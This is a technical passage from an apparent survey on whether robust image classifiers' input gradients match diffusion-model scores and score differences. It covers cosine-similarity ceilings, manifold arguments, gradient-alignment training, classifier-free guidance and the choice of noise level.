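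Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that countless different changes would make an image look more like a given class. Cosine similarity with one reference penalises all the others, however meaningful they look. This is a good argument for the looser measure when the question is whether gradients make sense to people. Cosine similarity is more suitable for testing whether a classifier has the gradient of the true class probability, because only one direction is then correct at each image and noise level.

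### The ceiling that an imperfect reference sets

Even a classifier with the correct gradient will not reach a cosine of 1 if the reference contains errors. Let t be the true vector and r = t + e the estimate from a diffusion model. We can assume that the error e is perpendicular to t, since an error along t only changes the length of the reference, unless it is large enough to reverse it. Let η be the length of e relative to t. A perfect gradient points along t, so its cosine with the reference is

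cos(t, r) = ‖t‖² / (‖t‖ × ‖t‖ √(1 + η²)) = 1/√(1 + η²)

Nobody knows η for real images, but a second diffusion model can help estimate it. Suppose its error has the same relative size as the first model's and is independent of it. In high dimensions the two errors are then nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of the two references contains only the shared part, ‖t‖². Each reference has squared length ‖t‖²(1 + η²), so their cosine is 1/(1 + η²). The ceiling is the square root of that cosine.

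| Relative error η | Agreement of two references | Ceiling for a perfect gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

The last row is close to the Gaussian example with 3,072 pixel values, where a 1% error in one score was nearly eight times as long as the score difference. A perfect classifier would reach a cosine of only about 0.13 there.

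The same reasoning can be used to estimate a classifier gradient's cosine with the true vector. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to those of the reference, the measured cosine equals the cosine with the true vector multiplied by the ceiling. For example, if two references have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, the ceiling is 0.5, so a measured cosine of 0.1 implies a cosine of 0.2 with the true vector. When the two references barely agree, this correction is of little use because it divides by a small and uncertain number.

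Comparing two references does not reveal errors they share. If two models make the same error, perpendicular to the true vector and equal in length, they agree perfectly and the estimated ceiling is 1, but the real ceiling is 0.71. Shared errors are likely when the models have the same training images, architecture and loss, so the estimate is usually too high. A classifier trained on those images may share the error too, and the cosine between its gradient and a reference can then exceed the real ceiling.

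### Where researchers have used cosine similarity

No published study appears to report cosines between the input gradients of trained classifiers and diffusion scores. Ganz and colleagues come closest. They use the cosine between input gradients and a score difference as a training loss, but they judge the alignment of the resulting gradients by looking at modified images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the internal representations of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with those of a diffusion model. The more robust classifiers tend to be more similar to the diffusion model, although the paper notes that their better accuracy on clean images could also explain this.

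Other studies compute the cosine between two scores or between two classifier gradients. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), for instance, compares a network's score with the exact score of its noised training set and reports an average cosine of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01.

Vaeth and colleagues used cosine similarity to check whether a classifier's gradient keeps its direction from one step of image generation to the next. They trained one classifier on noisy images and another on clean images only, using synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports balls. The cosine between successive gradients was high for the classifier trained on noisy images and close to zero for the other. When each classifier guided the diffusion model and labeled the resulting images, the one trained on noisy images assigned 97% of them to the intended class, compared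 with 16% for the one trained only on clean images.

They then smoothed the second classifier's gradients over time with Adam, a standard optimisation method. The cosine between successive gradients rose, but the success rate stayed at 16%. So gradients can be closely aligned with one another without pointing in a useful direction, and detecting this requires comparing them with an independent reference.

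## Using the score itself as the reference

Srinivas and colleagues compared robust classifiers' gradients with the score itself, without subtracting anything from it. The resemblance increased as training made a classifier more robust, peaked while the classifier was still accurate, and then decreased as robustness increased further. The same pattern appeared with several kinds of robust training. It is less clear what this pattern means, because the score differs from the ideal classifier's gradient in ways this experiment could not detect.

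### The classifiers and their references

All the classifiers were ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer network. Srinivas and colleagues used four kinds of robust training, each with a setting that controls its strength. Three were described above: adversarial training, gradient-norm regularization and training with noise, which they call randomized smoothing. The fourth, a smoothness penalty, adds to the loss the squared change in the network's output under Gaussian noise.

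Their CIFAR-10 similarity curves cover three of these methods, with ten random seeds each. They trained their own adversarially robust networks for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and downloaded existing ones for full-size ImageNet.

The scores came from pretrained diffusion models by Karras and colleagues. The noise levels, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet, were chosen for the visual quality of the resulting scores before any similarity was measured. Full-size ImageNet photographs were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels to compute their scores. The classifier's gradient on the full-size photograph therefore contains fine detail that the score lacks. LPIPS should tolerate this mismatch better than cosine similarity does.

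For both sets of ImageNet results, they compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit with the conditional score. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they added up the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the unconditional score. They plotted similarity as 1 − LPIPS, so higher values mean greater resemblance.

### Similarity rises, peaks and falls

On CIFAR-10, similarity rose gradually with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined, for all three methods. Accuracy was still high around the peak and dropped steeply at the strongest settings. The networks for 64-by-64 ImageNet showed the same pattern once Srinivas and colleagues had trained some of them to be excessively robust. For the downloaded full-size ImageNet networks, similarity only rose. Visually, the gradients resemble the score near the peak but not at either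 end.

The paper reports these similarities only as curves. An LPIPS value between two gradients would be hard to interpret anyway, so the shape of the curves is the main result.

Srinivas and colleagues call the three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The term "Bayes-aligned" implies that classifiers in the middle regime are close to Bayes-optimal, but the same curve could arise because robust training tends to make gradients smoother. If the gradients' texture starts out finer than the score's and ends up coarser, similarity will peak where the two textures match, regardless of what the classifier has learned about the image. The baseline that uses the score of a different image would help to separate the two explanations.

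### What the sum of all class gradients measures

The pairing used for the main CIFAR-10 results does not follow from Bayes' rule. The unconditional score weights the classes by their probabilities, as does the gradient of the log-sum-exp that Grathwohl and colleagues use, but a plain sum weights all classes equally.

In the one-pixel example, suppose a classifier's logits equal the log-densities of the two classes. At x = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, its logit gradients are 2.4 for white and −5.6 for black. Weighting them by 0.961 and 0.039 gives the correct unconditional score, 2.09, but adding them gives −3.2, which has the wrong sign. A sum of log-densities is the logarithm of their product, so its gradient points towards images that are plausible for every class at once, in this case a mid-grey pixel that matches neither clean image.

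A more serious problem is that softmax cancels any shift common to all the logits. Each logit is the average logit plus a deviation, and the class probabilities depend only on the deviations. The deviations sum to zero, so the sum of the logit gradients is the number of classes times the gradient of the average logit. The main CIFAR-10 curves therefore compare the score with the gradient of a quantity that has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

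Training has little direct control over the sum of the logits' input gradients. In a ResNet-18, each logit is a weighted sum of the same 512 learned features, with separate weights for each class. When the loss depends only on the class probabilities, as in adversarial training or training with noise, the gradient-descent updates to the ten classes' weights sum to zero. The average weights therefore keep their random starting values, except that weight decay, if used, shrinks them. The summed gradient is then the gradient of a random mixture of learned features, so any resemblance to a score must come from the features, not from how the network uses them to choose a class.

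Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the predicted class's logit gradient and a conditional diffusion model, and reported no qualitative difference, so the result does not depend on the questionable sum. But if two such different gradients produce the same curve, the measure probably reflects something common to all the logit gradients of a robust network.

The change of reference may also have made little difference. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper by Ganz and colleagues, notes that the conditional and unconditional scores are almost identical at low noise levels. At those levels, a gradient that resembles one will also resemble the other, even if it contains nothing specific to the class.

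### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues justify using the score as an approximate proxy for the ideal gradient by arguing that the conditional score and the ideal gradient both lie in the *tangent space* at an image. This is the flat space of all directions that run along the data manifold there.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) had already proposed that a map of important pixels looks meaningful to people when it is aligned with the tangent space. They found this tendency on five datasets, from handwritten digits to chest X-rays.

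Srinivas and colleagues added a mechanism they call *off-manifold robustness*, in which the classifier responds less to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it. For very small changes, the gradient determines the response. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every pixel changes the output by its inner product with the gradient, and the average square of that change is s² times the gradient's squared length. If we remove the tangent part of the noise, only the part of the gradient outside the tangent space contributes. Dividing the average squared change from this remaining noise by the average from the full noise gives the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space.

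They argue that robust training should reduce this fraction because it discourages sensitivity in every direction, while the classification loss rewards sensitivity only in directions in which the data vary. In a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights, the best weights are a linear combination of the training images, so a change perpendicular to all those images does not affect the output. They offer no proof for deep networks and rely on experiments.

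To estimate the tangent spaces, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. They then perturbed images by a fixed amount, about 10% of the input, either within the 128-dimensional tangent space or perpendicular to it. Classifiers with little or no robust training responded more to the perpendicular changes. Stronger robust training reduced that response, while the response to tangent changes at first stayed roughly constant. At the strongest settings, both responses and accuracy fell.

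Robust gradients may lean towards the manifold while most of their squared length still lies outside the tangent space. A perpendicular perturbation is spread over 2,944 dimensions and a tangent one over only 128. In the linear approximation, a classifier that responds equally to both has 128/3,072, or 4.2%, of its gradient's squared length in the tangent space, the share expected of a random vector. Even if it responds three times as strongly to tangent perturbations, the share is only 28%.

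*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also finds only a weak effect. It compares the main directions of variation among images that a network confidently assigns to a class with those among natural images. The directions agree at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones. This evidence is indirect because it concerns large sets of images, not the gradient at a single photograph.

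### Whether the score lies in the tangent space

Srinivas and colleagues' proof that the ideal gradient lies in the tangent space assumes, by definition, that the conditional scores lie there too. The scores of noised densities generally do not. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, split the score into a part that describes how the data are distributed on the manifold and a part that points from the noisy image back to it. If the manifold is flat, the two parts are perpendicular. With noise of standard deviation σ and no rescaling of the image, the second part is (π(x) − x)/σ², where π(x) is the point on the manifold nearest to x.

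On noisy images, the part of the score perpendicular to the image manifold dominates. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a flat 128-dimensional manifold, the noise would also fill the other 2,944 dimensions, giving the perpendicular part an average squared length of 2,944/σ². The tangent part would have at most 128/σ². The perpendicular part would therefore account for at least 95% of the score's average squared length at any noise level.

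In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for curved manifolds. At a fixed point close to the manifold but not on it, the cosine between the score and the direction to the nearest manifold point approaches 1 as the noise level goes to zero. They use this to estimate the manifold's dimension by adding a little noise to an image many times, collecting the scores, and counting the directions in which the scores have almost no component. Using trained diffusion models, they estimated 11 and 51 dimensions for spheres that have 10 and 50.

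The justification works better for the score at a clean image. Such an image is already on the manifold, so if the manifold is flat, the score has no part pointing back to it and lies entirely in the tangent space. If the manifold is curved, the score can point off it even at a clean image. Suppose the clean data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. At a point on the circle, the best denoiser averages the clean points on both sides, and this average lies inside the circle. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.86 from the centre, so the score has a length of (1 − 0.86)/0.25, or about 0.55, and points straight at the centre, with no tangent part.

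The ideal gradient can lie in the tangent space even when the scores do not. If all classes share one flat manifold, their conditional scores have the same perpendicular component, which cancels in the Bayes identity. If the classes lie on separate pieces, the perpendicular components may not cancel. In the one-pixel example, the manifold consists of two points, black and white, so turning a black pixel white means leaving it. This manifold has no tangent directions, yet the gradient of the log-odds is 8.

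Even when both vectors lie in the tangent space, they can point in different directions. Sharing a 128-dimensional tangent space raises the chance level of the cosine from 0.018 to 0.09, but the cosine can still be positive or negative.

### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues note that the score differs from the ideal gradient, which is zero on the distractor, such as a background that is independent of the class. The *signal* is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only a distractor, and they hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they are confined to the signal.

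They tested part of this with handwritten digits. Each 56-by-28-pixel image contained a digit and the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the classifier's output changed. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

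This result supports the idea that robust classifiers ignore distractors, but it also counts against using the score as the reference. A denoiser has to restore the letter as well as the digit, so the score describes both. If the score has the same squared length on the two halves of the image, a gradient that matches it perfectly on the digit and is zero on the letter has a cosine of 0.71 with the whole score. If the digit accounts for a quarter of the score's squared length, a gradient that is zero on the letter can reach a cosine of at most 0.5. A classifier's gradient can therefore become less similar to the score as the classifier gets better at ignoring the background.

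How much this affects real photographs is unknown. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor, because the background helps to predict the class. In CIFAR-10, for instance, blue sky is evidence for an aeroplane. The ideal gradient would then cover the background too, but it would contain only what makes the sky evidence for one class over another. The score also contains everything else that makes the sky look like sky.

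## Using the difference between conditional and unconditional scores

The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores equals the gradient of a class's true log-probability, unlike the score alone. Ganz and colleagues used this difference as a training target for classifiers, and the resulting classifiers were much harder to fool. Designers of image generators also use it, on a far larger scale. Both uses suggest that the difference contains real information about the classes, but neither requires it to be accurate.

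### Training a classifier on score differences

Ganz and colleagues tested whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust, the reverse of the usual observation that robust classifiers have aligned gradients. Robust training produces both properties at once, so they could not use it to test whether one leads to the other. Instead, they aligned the gradients without training the classifier on any perturbed images. They did this in four steps for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

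1. They trained one diffusion model with eleven labels (C + 1 labels for a dataset with C classes). The extra label means "no class". One training example in ten carried it, and these examples came equally from all ten classes. With the extra label, the network estimates the unconditional score.
2. For every training image, they computed the estimates for all eleven labels at one middle noise level.
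3. They subtracted the no-class estimate from each of the other ten. This gave one target vector per class for each image, or 500,000 vectors for the 50,000 training images.
4. They trained the classifier on its usual loss plus a term that rewards alignment with the targets.

The full loss for an image x is

cross-entropy + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), t_c(x))]

Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the correct class, f_c is the logit of class c, t_c(x) is the target for that class, and λ sets the weight of the alignment term. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' length, so the alignment term does not directly shrink them, unlike gradient-norm regularization.

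The targets estimate gradients of log-probabilities, but the loss applies them to gradients of logits. The two are compatible in principle because a network can use its log-probabilities as logits. If the targets were exact and matched the noise level of the classifier's images, such a network could minimize both the cross-entropy and alignment terms. The alignment term would also help determine the shift common to all logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain.

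Nine of the ten targets for each image are for classes the image doesn't belong to. For a photograph of a ship, they are directions that would make it more like a horse, a frog and so on. This matters because the log-probability gradient shrinks only for the class the classifier is confident in. In the one-pixel example, at x = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the gradient is 0.013 for white but −7.99 for black. The cosine gives both targets the same weight, even though a tiny estimation error could reverse the one for white.

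Ganz and colleagues used a single network for all the labels to avoid rescaling one model's outputs to match another's. A shared network may also make the subtraction more accurate, because two separately trained networks are less likely to make the same errors. If e_c and e_u are the errors in the conditional and unconditional estimates, the error in the difference is e_c − e_u, so any error common to both cancels. When e_c and e_u have equal length, the error in the difference is 1.41 times as long as either if they are unrelated, but only 0.14 times as long if their cosine is 0.99.

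### How robust the classifiers became

Ganz and colleagues tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, some of which do not need the classifier's gradients. In the main test, the attacker could change each image by a Euclidean (L2) distance of up to 0.5. They compared score differences with three crude targets: the vectors from the training image to an arbitrary image of the desired class, to the average of all images in that class, and to the most similar image in a sample from it.

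| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| Target: one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 78.06% | 15.47% |
| Target: class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 78.98% | 13.73% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 79.00% | 13.91% |
| Target: score difference | 78.56% | 55.39% | 85.75% | 61.02% |
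| L2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 72.81% | 42.99% |

Training ResNet-18 on score differences gave eight points more accuracy under attack than the best crude target and five points less than adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by 15 points. When the attacker could instead change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the network trained on score differences had an accuracy of 23.97%, compared with 37.59% for one trained adversarially against that kind of attack.

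Using score differences as targets improved even the clean accuracy of ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the targets acted as a regularizer, which such a flexible network needs on a small dataset. Adversarial training was a weak baseline here because its clean accuracy was below that of standard training.

Score differences also did well on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, each 96 by 96 pixels. Their accuracy under the L2 attack was 65.96%, compared with 58.90% for class means and 46.04% for L2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, under the same attack, score differences reached 29.25%, class means 19.94% and L2 adversarial training 30.51%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, score differences reached 25.21% and class means 19.21%.

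Score differences therefore beat class means on every dataset, which is the best evidence in these experiments that the reference carries information beyond a rough direction towards the class. However, the comparison is not entirely clean, because Ganz and colleagues chose the best λ for each kind of target. For ViT, λ was 3 for score differences and 0.1 for the crude targets, so the alignment term had thirty times the weight. They take this to mean that better targets deserve more weight. That is plausible, but a larger λ also made networks more robust when the target stayed the same. The CIFAR-100 result is less open to this objection, because the weights were 1 and 0.5 and the gap was still nine points.

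The alignment loss also improved classifiers that were already robust. Ganz and colleagues added it to TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described earlier, on a larger network. Accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under the per-pixel attack used in training and from 57.41% to 62.66% under the L2 attack, while clean accuracy rose from 83.04% to 84.59%. When they added the loss to ordinary L2 adversarial training, accuracy under the attack used in training rose by only 0.91 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points.

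No one appears to have published an exact replication of these experiments or a stronger attack on the trained networks. Score differences have also not become a standard part of robust training. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, arguably the most effective method to date is adversarial training with extra images generated by diffusion models.

### Why useful targets need not be accurate

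A target does not need to be very accurate to be useful. The vector from an image to a class mean points in the same direction as that class's conditional score at a very high noise level, where almost all detail has disappeared. Targets based on class means still raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from zero to 47%.

A synthetic experiment by Ganz and colleagues suggests why. They placed 6,000 points along a straight line in a plane, in clusters that alternated between two classes, and trained a small network to tell the classes apart. The standard network classified every clean test point correctly but failed on every attacked one, because its decision boundary ran so close to the line that a small sideways step crossed it. When they trained the network's gradients to point towards the nearest example of the target class, accuracy under attack rose to 75.5%. Those targets run along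 the line, so aligning with them removes the sideways part of the gradient. Any other target along the line with the correct sign would do the same, even if it were unrelated to the true class probabilities.

The closest follow-up, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, goes further by using a target with no class information. They trained an ImageNet classifier to align its logit gradients with a map of the image's edges, which is the same for every class. The gradient tends to be largest in flat regions of the image in ordinary networks, but near edges in robust ones. Against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the edge target raised accuracy from 0% to 35.02%, compared with 56.16% for adversarial training. Penalizing the length of the loss gradient instead gave 51.58%.

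If aligning a classifier's gradients with an edge map makes it robust, then robustness alone is not evidence that a target is close to the true log-probability gradient, because an edge map contains no information about how to turn a dog into a cat. The advantage of score differences over class means is better evidence, but it could come from the subtraction or the lower noise level. Training on the conditional score alone, at the same noise level as the difference, would separate the two effects. Ganz and colleagues' published comparisons do not include this test.

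### The same difference in image generators

Classifier-free guidance relies on the same construction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network with class labels and a null label that stands for "no class". To generate an image of class c, they replaced the conditional score with

s_c + w (s_c − s_u)

where s_c and s_u are the conditional and unconditional estimates and w is the strength of the guidance. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception Score from 53.7 to 260.2. A separate classifier could recognize the images much more confidently, so the difference evidently contains class information. The images also became less varied, and the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened from 1.8 to 26.2.

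Jiao and colleagues later proved, more precisely, that guidance lowers the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that a generated image belongs to the intended class. Images with a very low p dominate this average, so the theorem is mainly about avoiding such images. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference between conditional and unconditional scores to teach a fast image generator to follow text prompts, and interprets this difference as the gradient of an implicit classifier.

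Good images are weak evidence that the difference is accurate. Sadat and colleagues replaced the unconditional estimate with the conditional estimate for a random label. They argue that a label chosen independently of the image carries no information about it, so the network should behave as if it had no label. They concede that the two estimates need not be equal, because the network was not trained on such mismatched pairs. Given a random label d, an exact conditional denoiser would return the score of class d, so the subtraction would give the gradient of the log-odds of c against d, which is a different vector. Yet the generated images were almost identical to those from standard guidance.

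### What can go wrong in the subtraction

The effect of score errors depends on the class. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 pixel values, a 1% error in one score was much larger than the score difference for class 1, to which the image almost certainly belonged. The true difference has length 3.93 for class 2, compared with 0.07 for class 1. Even with unrelated 1% errors in both scores, a perfect classifier gradient for class 2 would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the estimated difference. Comparisons are therefore likely to be much more reliable for classes to which the image does not belong.

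This calculation assumes that the conditional and unconditional errors are unrelated. *CFG-OEC* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) shows that the error of guided image generation contains a cross term that depends on how the two errors align. Measuring this alignment requires knowing the true noise, so for practical image generation the paper estimates it from the model's predictions.

When one network estimates both scores, the unconditional estimate can be worse. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that the unconditional task is harder, because it covers every class at once, and usually receives only a small part of the training. One of their ImageNet models had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without. Ganz and colleagues' construction may have a similar weakness. On CIFAR-100, the extra label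 had to cover all 100 classes, but only one training example in a hundred carried it, about as many as for each real class.

The less accurate estimate corresponds to a more spread-out density, so the difference points partly towards the class and partly from the more spread-out density towards the sharper one. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, Karras and colleagues found that the second part pulled samples towards the middle of the data.

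They then tested a difference that contained no class information. They damaged a good ImageNet model by randomly switching off 5% of its internal activations, which worsened its Fréchet Inception Distance from 2.56 to 4.98. A second copy, with 10% switched off, scored 15.00. Both copies received the same class label, so their estimates differed only because of their errors. Guiding the first copy with this difference brought its distance back to 2.55.

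*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) argues that model error also dominates the difference between conditional and unconditional predictions in ordinary classifier-free guidance. Guidance helps only in a middle range of noise levels, where the two predictions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, nearly coincide. Using a larger diffusion model as the standard, the paper finds that model error contributes more to the difference in this range than the class or prompt does. The same problem may affect Ganz and colleagues' method, which uses a middle noise level, although the range may differ for a small CIFAR-10 model.

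Using the log-odds of two classes avoids the unconditional estimate and its error e_u. Estimating the score is then the same kind of task for both labels, and in a balanced dataset both get a similar amount of training. Ho and Salimans also mention computing the unconditional score from the conditional ones, but this requires weighting them by the class probabilities of the noisy image, which must themselves be estimated.

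A simple check can reveal some of the errors. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck*, decide when to switch on guidance by subtracting the average squared length of the unconditional score from that of the conditional score. For exact scores, the result must equal the average squared length of the score difference, because the unconditional score is the probability-weighted average of the conditional ones. A trained model's score estimates are inconsistent if the two numbers differ by more than sampling error, but the estimates can still be wrong if the numbers match.

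A model can generate good images with each label separately and still have errors in the difference between its conditional and unconditional scores. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies a kind of score error that moves probability around without changing the density at that moment. Such an error is harmless only for its own density. The conditional and unconditional densities differ, so these errors can become harmful when guidance combines the two estimates. Strong guidance also multiplies errors, and *What does guidance do?* (2024) finds that this can push samples outside the range of the data.

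A more direct test of the Bayes identity is to train all its parts separately. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) compares a conditional diffusion model with an unconditional one plus the gradient of a trained classifier. The two would behave identically if every component were exact, but the trained versions followed different paths from noise to data. With a linear classifier, many samples ended up in the wrong class. The mismatch does not show which component was inaccurate, and in these experiments the classifier's characteristics had the most influence on the result.

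Finally, the estimated difference may not be the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans note that it is "not in general the (scaled) gradient of any classifier", because an ordinary denoising network is not constrained to output a gradient. The matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) of a gradient field is symmetric, but *DiffAug* (2023) notes that the Jacobians of trained score networks are not exactly symmetric.

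Suppose the true log-odds gradient for two-pixel images is (4, 0) everywhere, and the estimate adds a small rotating error, 0.1 × (−x₂, x₁). Adding up the changes in log-odds that the estimate implies once around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, gives 0.63. An exact gradient would give zero, so no classifier can match this reference at every point. But the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is above 0.999 everywhere on the circle, so an estimate that is not exactly a gradient can still be a very good reference.

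## Choosing the noise level

The reference direction given by a score depends on the noise level σ. Some noise is necessary because clean images on a thin manifold have no ordinary density. With too much noise, the reference hardly depends on the image. A classifier trained with Gaussian noise has one correct σ between these extremes, but nobody knows of one for adversarially trained classifiers.

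### Too little noise and too much

In a simple example, each image has two pixel values. The first, the label coordinate, has a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The second, the empty coordinate, is 0 in every clean image. The data manifold is therefore a line. The density is zero off the line and infinite on it, so its logarithm has no gradient.

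Adding noise spreads the data over the whole plane. The variance within each class becomes 0.25 + σ² in the label coordinate and σ² in the empty one. At the point (0.5, 0.01), just off the line, the conditional score of the positive class is

((1 − 0.5)/(0.25 + σ²), −0.01/σ²)

| σ | Conditional score | Score difference | Best possible accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2.0, −100) | (0.14, 0) | 97.7% |
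| 0.5 | (1.0, −0.04) | (0.48, 0) | 92.1% |
| 5 | (0.02, −0.0004) | (0.04, 0) | 57.9% |

At σ = 0.01, the score points almost straight back to the line. At σ = 5, the score difference hardly depends on the image. It is 0.04 at label coordinates of both 0.5 and −0.5, whereas at σ = 0.5 it is 0.48 at 0.5 and 3.52 at −0.5.

Ganz and colleagues saw this trade-off when they displayed score differences at several noise levels. The differences were unrelated to the input image at high noise, had no visible meaning at low noise, and showed features of the target class at middle levels. They think low noise fails because the conditional and unconditional scores are nearly identical there. In the example, these scores are (2.00, −100) and (1.86, −100) at σ = 0.01.

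As in the Gaussian example with 3,072 pixel values, the difference between the two scores is hard to estimate because a 1% error in either score is seven times as long as the exact difference. At σ = 0.5, a 1% error in the conditional score is only about 2% as long as the difference.

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025) tested whether trained networks preserve the cancellation described earlier, in which subtracting one score from another removes the parts that point back to a shared manifold. On Gaussian data that were almost flat in some directions, the networks modeled the data distribution poorly at low noise, but their score differences still gave correct estimates of the information shared between the data and the conditioning variable. These estimates got worse when the data became too flat.

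In the one-pixel example, where the classes do not share a manifold, the log-odds gradient is 2/σ², so it rises from 8 at σ = 0.5 to 20,000 at σ = 0.01.

### How the noise level changes the direction

In the two-pixel example, σ changes only the length of the score difference. Usually it also changes the direction, because noise hides fine detail first. Suppose we replace the empty coordinate with a fine one that has class means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In clean data, the class means are then four standard deviations apart in both coordinates, so the two are equally informative.

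The gradient of the log-odds is the distance between the class means in each coordinate, divided by the noised variance. At σ = 0.01 it is (8.0, 76.9), which points mostly along the fine coordinate. At σ = 0.5 it is (4.0, 0.79), which points mostly along the label coordinate. The cosine between these two exact references is only 0.29, so a classifier whose gradient matches one perfectly will score poorly against the other.

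This also suggests why the gradients of robust classifiers might resemble scores at fairly high noise levels. An adversary who can move an image by 0.2 can shift the fine coordinate all the way from one class mean to the other, but can shift the label coordinate only a tenth of the way. Robust training therefore favours the label coordinate, as does a higher σ.

### Noise levels at which class information appears

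Recent research on image generation measures *class information*, which is a less subjective guide to choosing a noise level than the appearance of the score. Class information at a noise level is how much observing the noisy image reduces uncertainty about the label. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) writes it as H(c) − H(c | x), where H(c) is the entropy of the label c and H(c | x) is the entropy remaining once the noisy image x is known.

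*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević et al., 2026) derives how quickly this information disappears as the noise grows. Each pair of classes contributes to this rate the probability of the wrong class multiplied by the squared distance between the two conditional scores, averaged over noisy images. This product is appreciable only at intermediate noise levels, because the probability of the wrong class is tiny at low noise and the conditional scores are nearly equal at high noise.

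For Gaussian classes, most class information is lost at noise levels where the ratio of the squared distance between the class means to the noised variance is of order one. In the two-pixel example, this ratio is 16 at σ = 0.01, 8 at σ = 0.5, 1 at σ = 1.94 and 0.16 at σ = 5. If the class means were half as far apart, it would equal 1 at σ = 0.87. Similar classes therefore need a lower noise level than dissimilar ones, and a single σ cannot suit every pair in a dataset.

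Handke and colleagues also show that the relevant σ grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, if the distance between class means grows at that rate too. Doubling an image's width and height would then double σ. Srinivas and colleagues used a σ of 0.5 for 32 by 32 pixel images and 1.2 for 64 by 64 pixel images, which is roughly consistent with this rule even though the datasets differ. The transition is gradual when the noise is simply added to the image, as in the models of Karras and colleagues, so a fairly wide range of σ may be useful.

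Real images show the same general pattern. Handke and colleagues estimated how much class information is lost at each noise level in an ImageNet diffusion model and in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found that most of the loss occurs at intermediate levels. Premkumar trained an encoder to give a diffusion model of handwritten digits one code for low noise and another for the rest of the process. When the low-noise code covered the first tenth of the process, it showed almost no grouping by digit, while the other code separated the digits clearly.

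*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a window of noise levels at which the whole image still identifies the class but a local patch no longer does. In the paper's experiment with ImageNet crops, smaller crops lost their class at lower noise. A reference direction from the upper part of this window therefore depends on evidence from across the image, and could disagree with a classifier that relies on local texture.

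These findings show at which noise levels a diffusion model has to learn differences between classes, so its score difference is probably easiest to estimate at those levels. They do not show that the same σ is correct for a classifier of clean images. In the two-pixel example, the log-odds gradient is 8.0 at σ = 0.01, 4.0 at σ = 0.5 and 0.08 at σ = 5. It is largest at the smallest σ, where hardly any class information is being lost.

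### Clean images as inputs

A classifier's input is usually a clean image, but the score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Ganz and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a class has about the same log-probability for the clean image as for its noisy version. However, similar probabilities can have different gradients. At the point (0.5, 0.01), raising σ from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the positive class's probability from 98% to 88% but more than triples the score difference, from 0.14 to 0.48.

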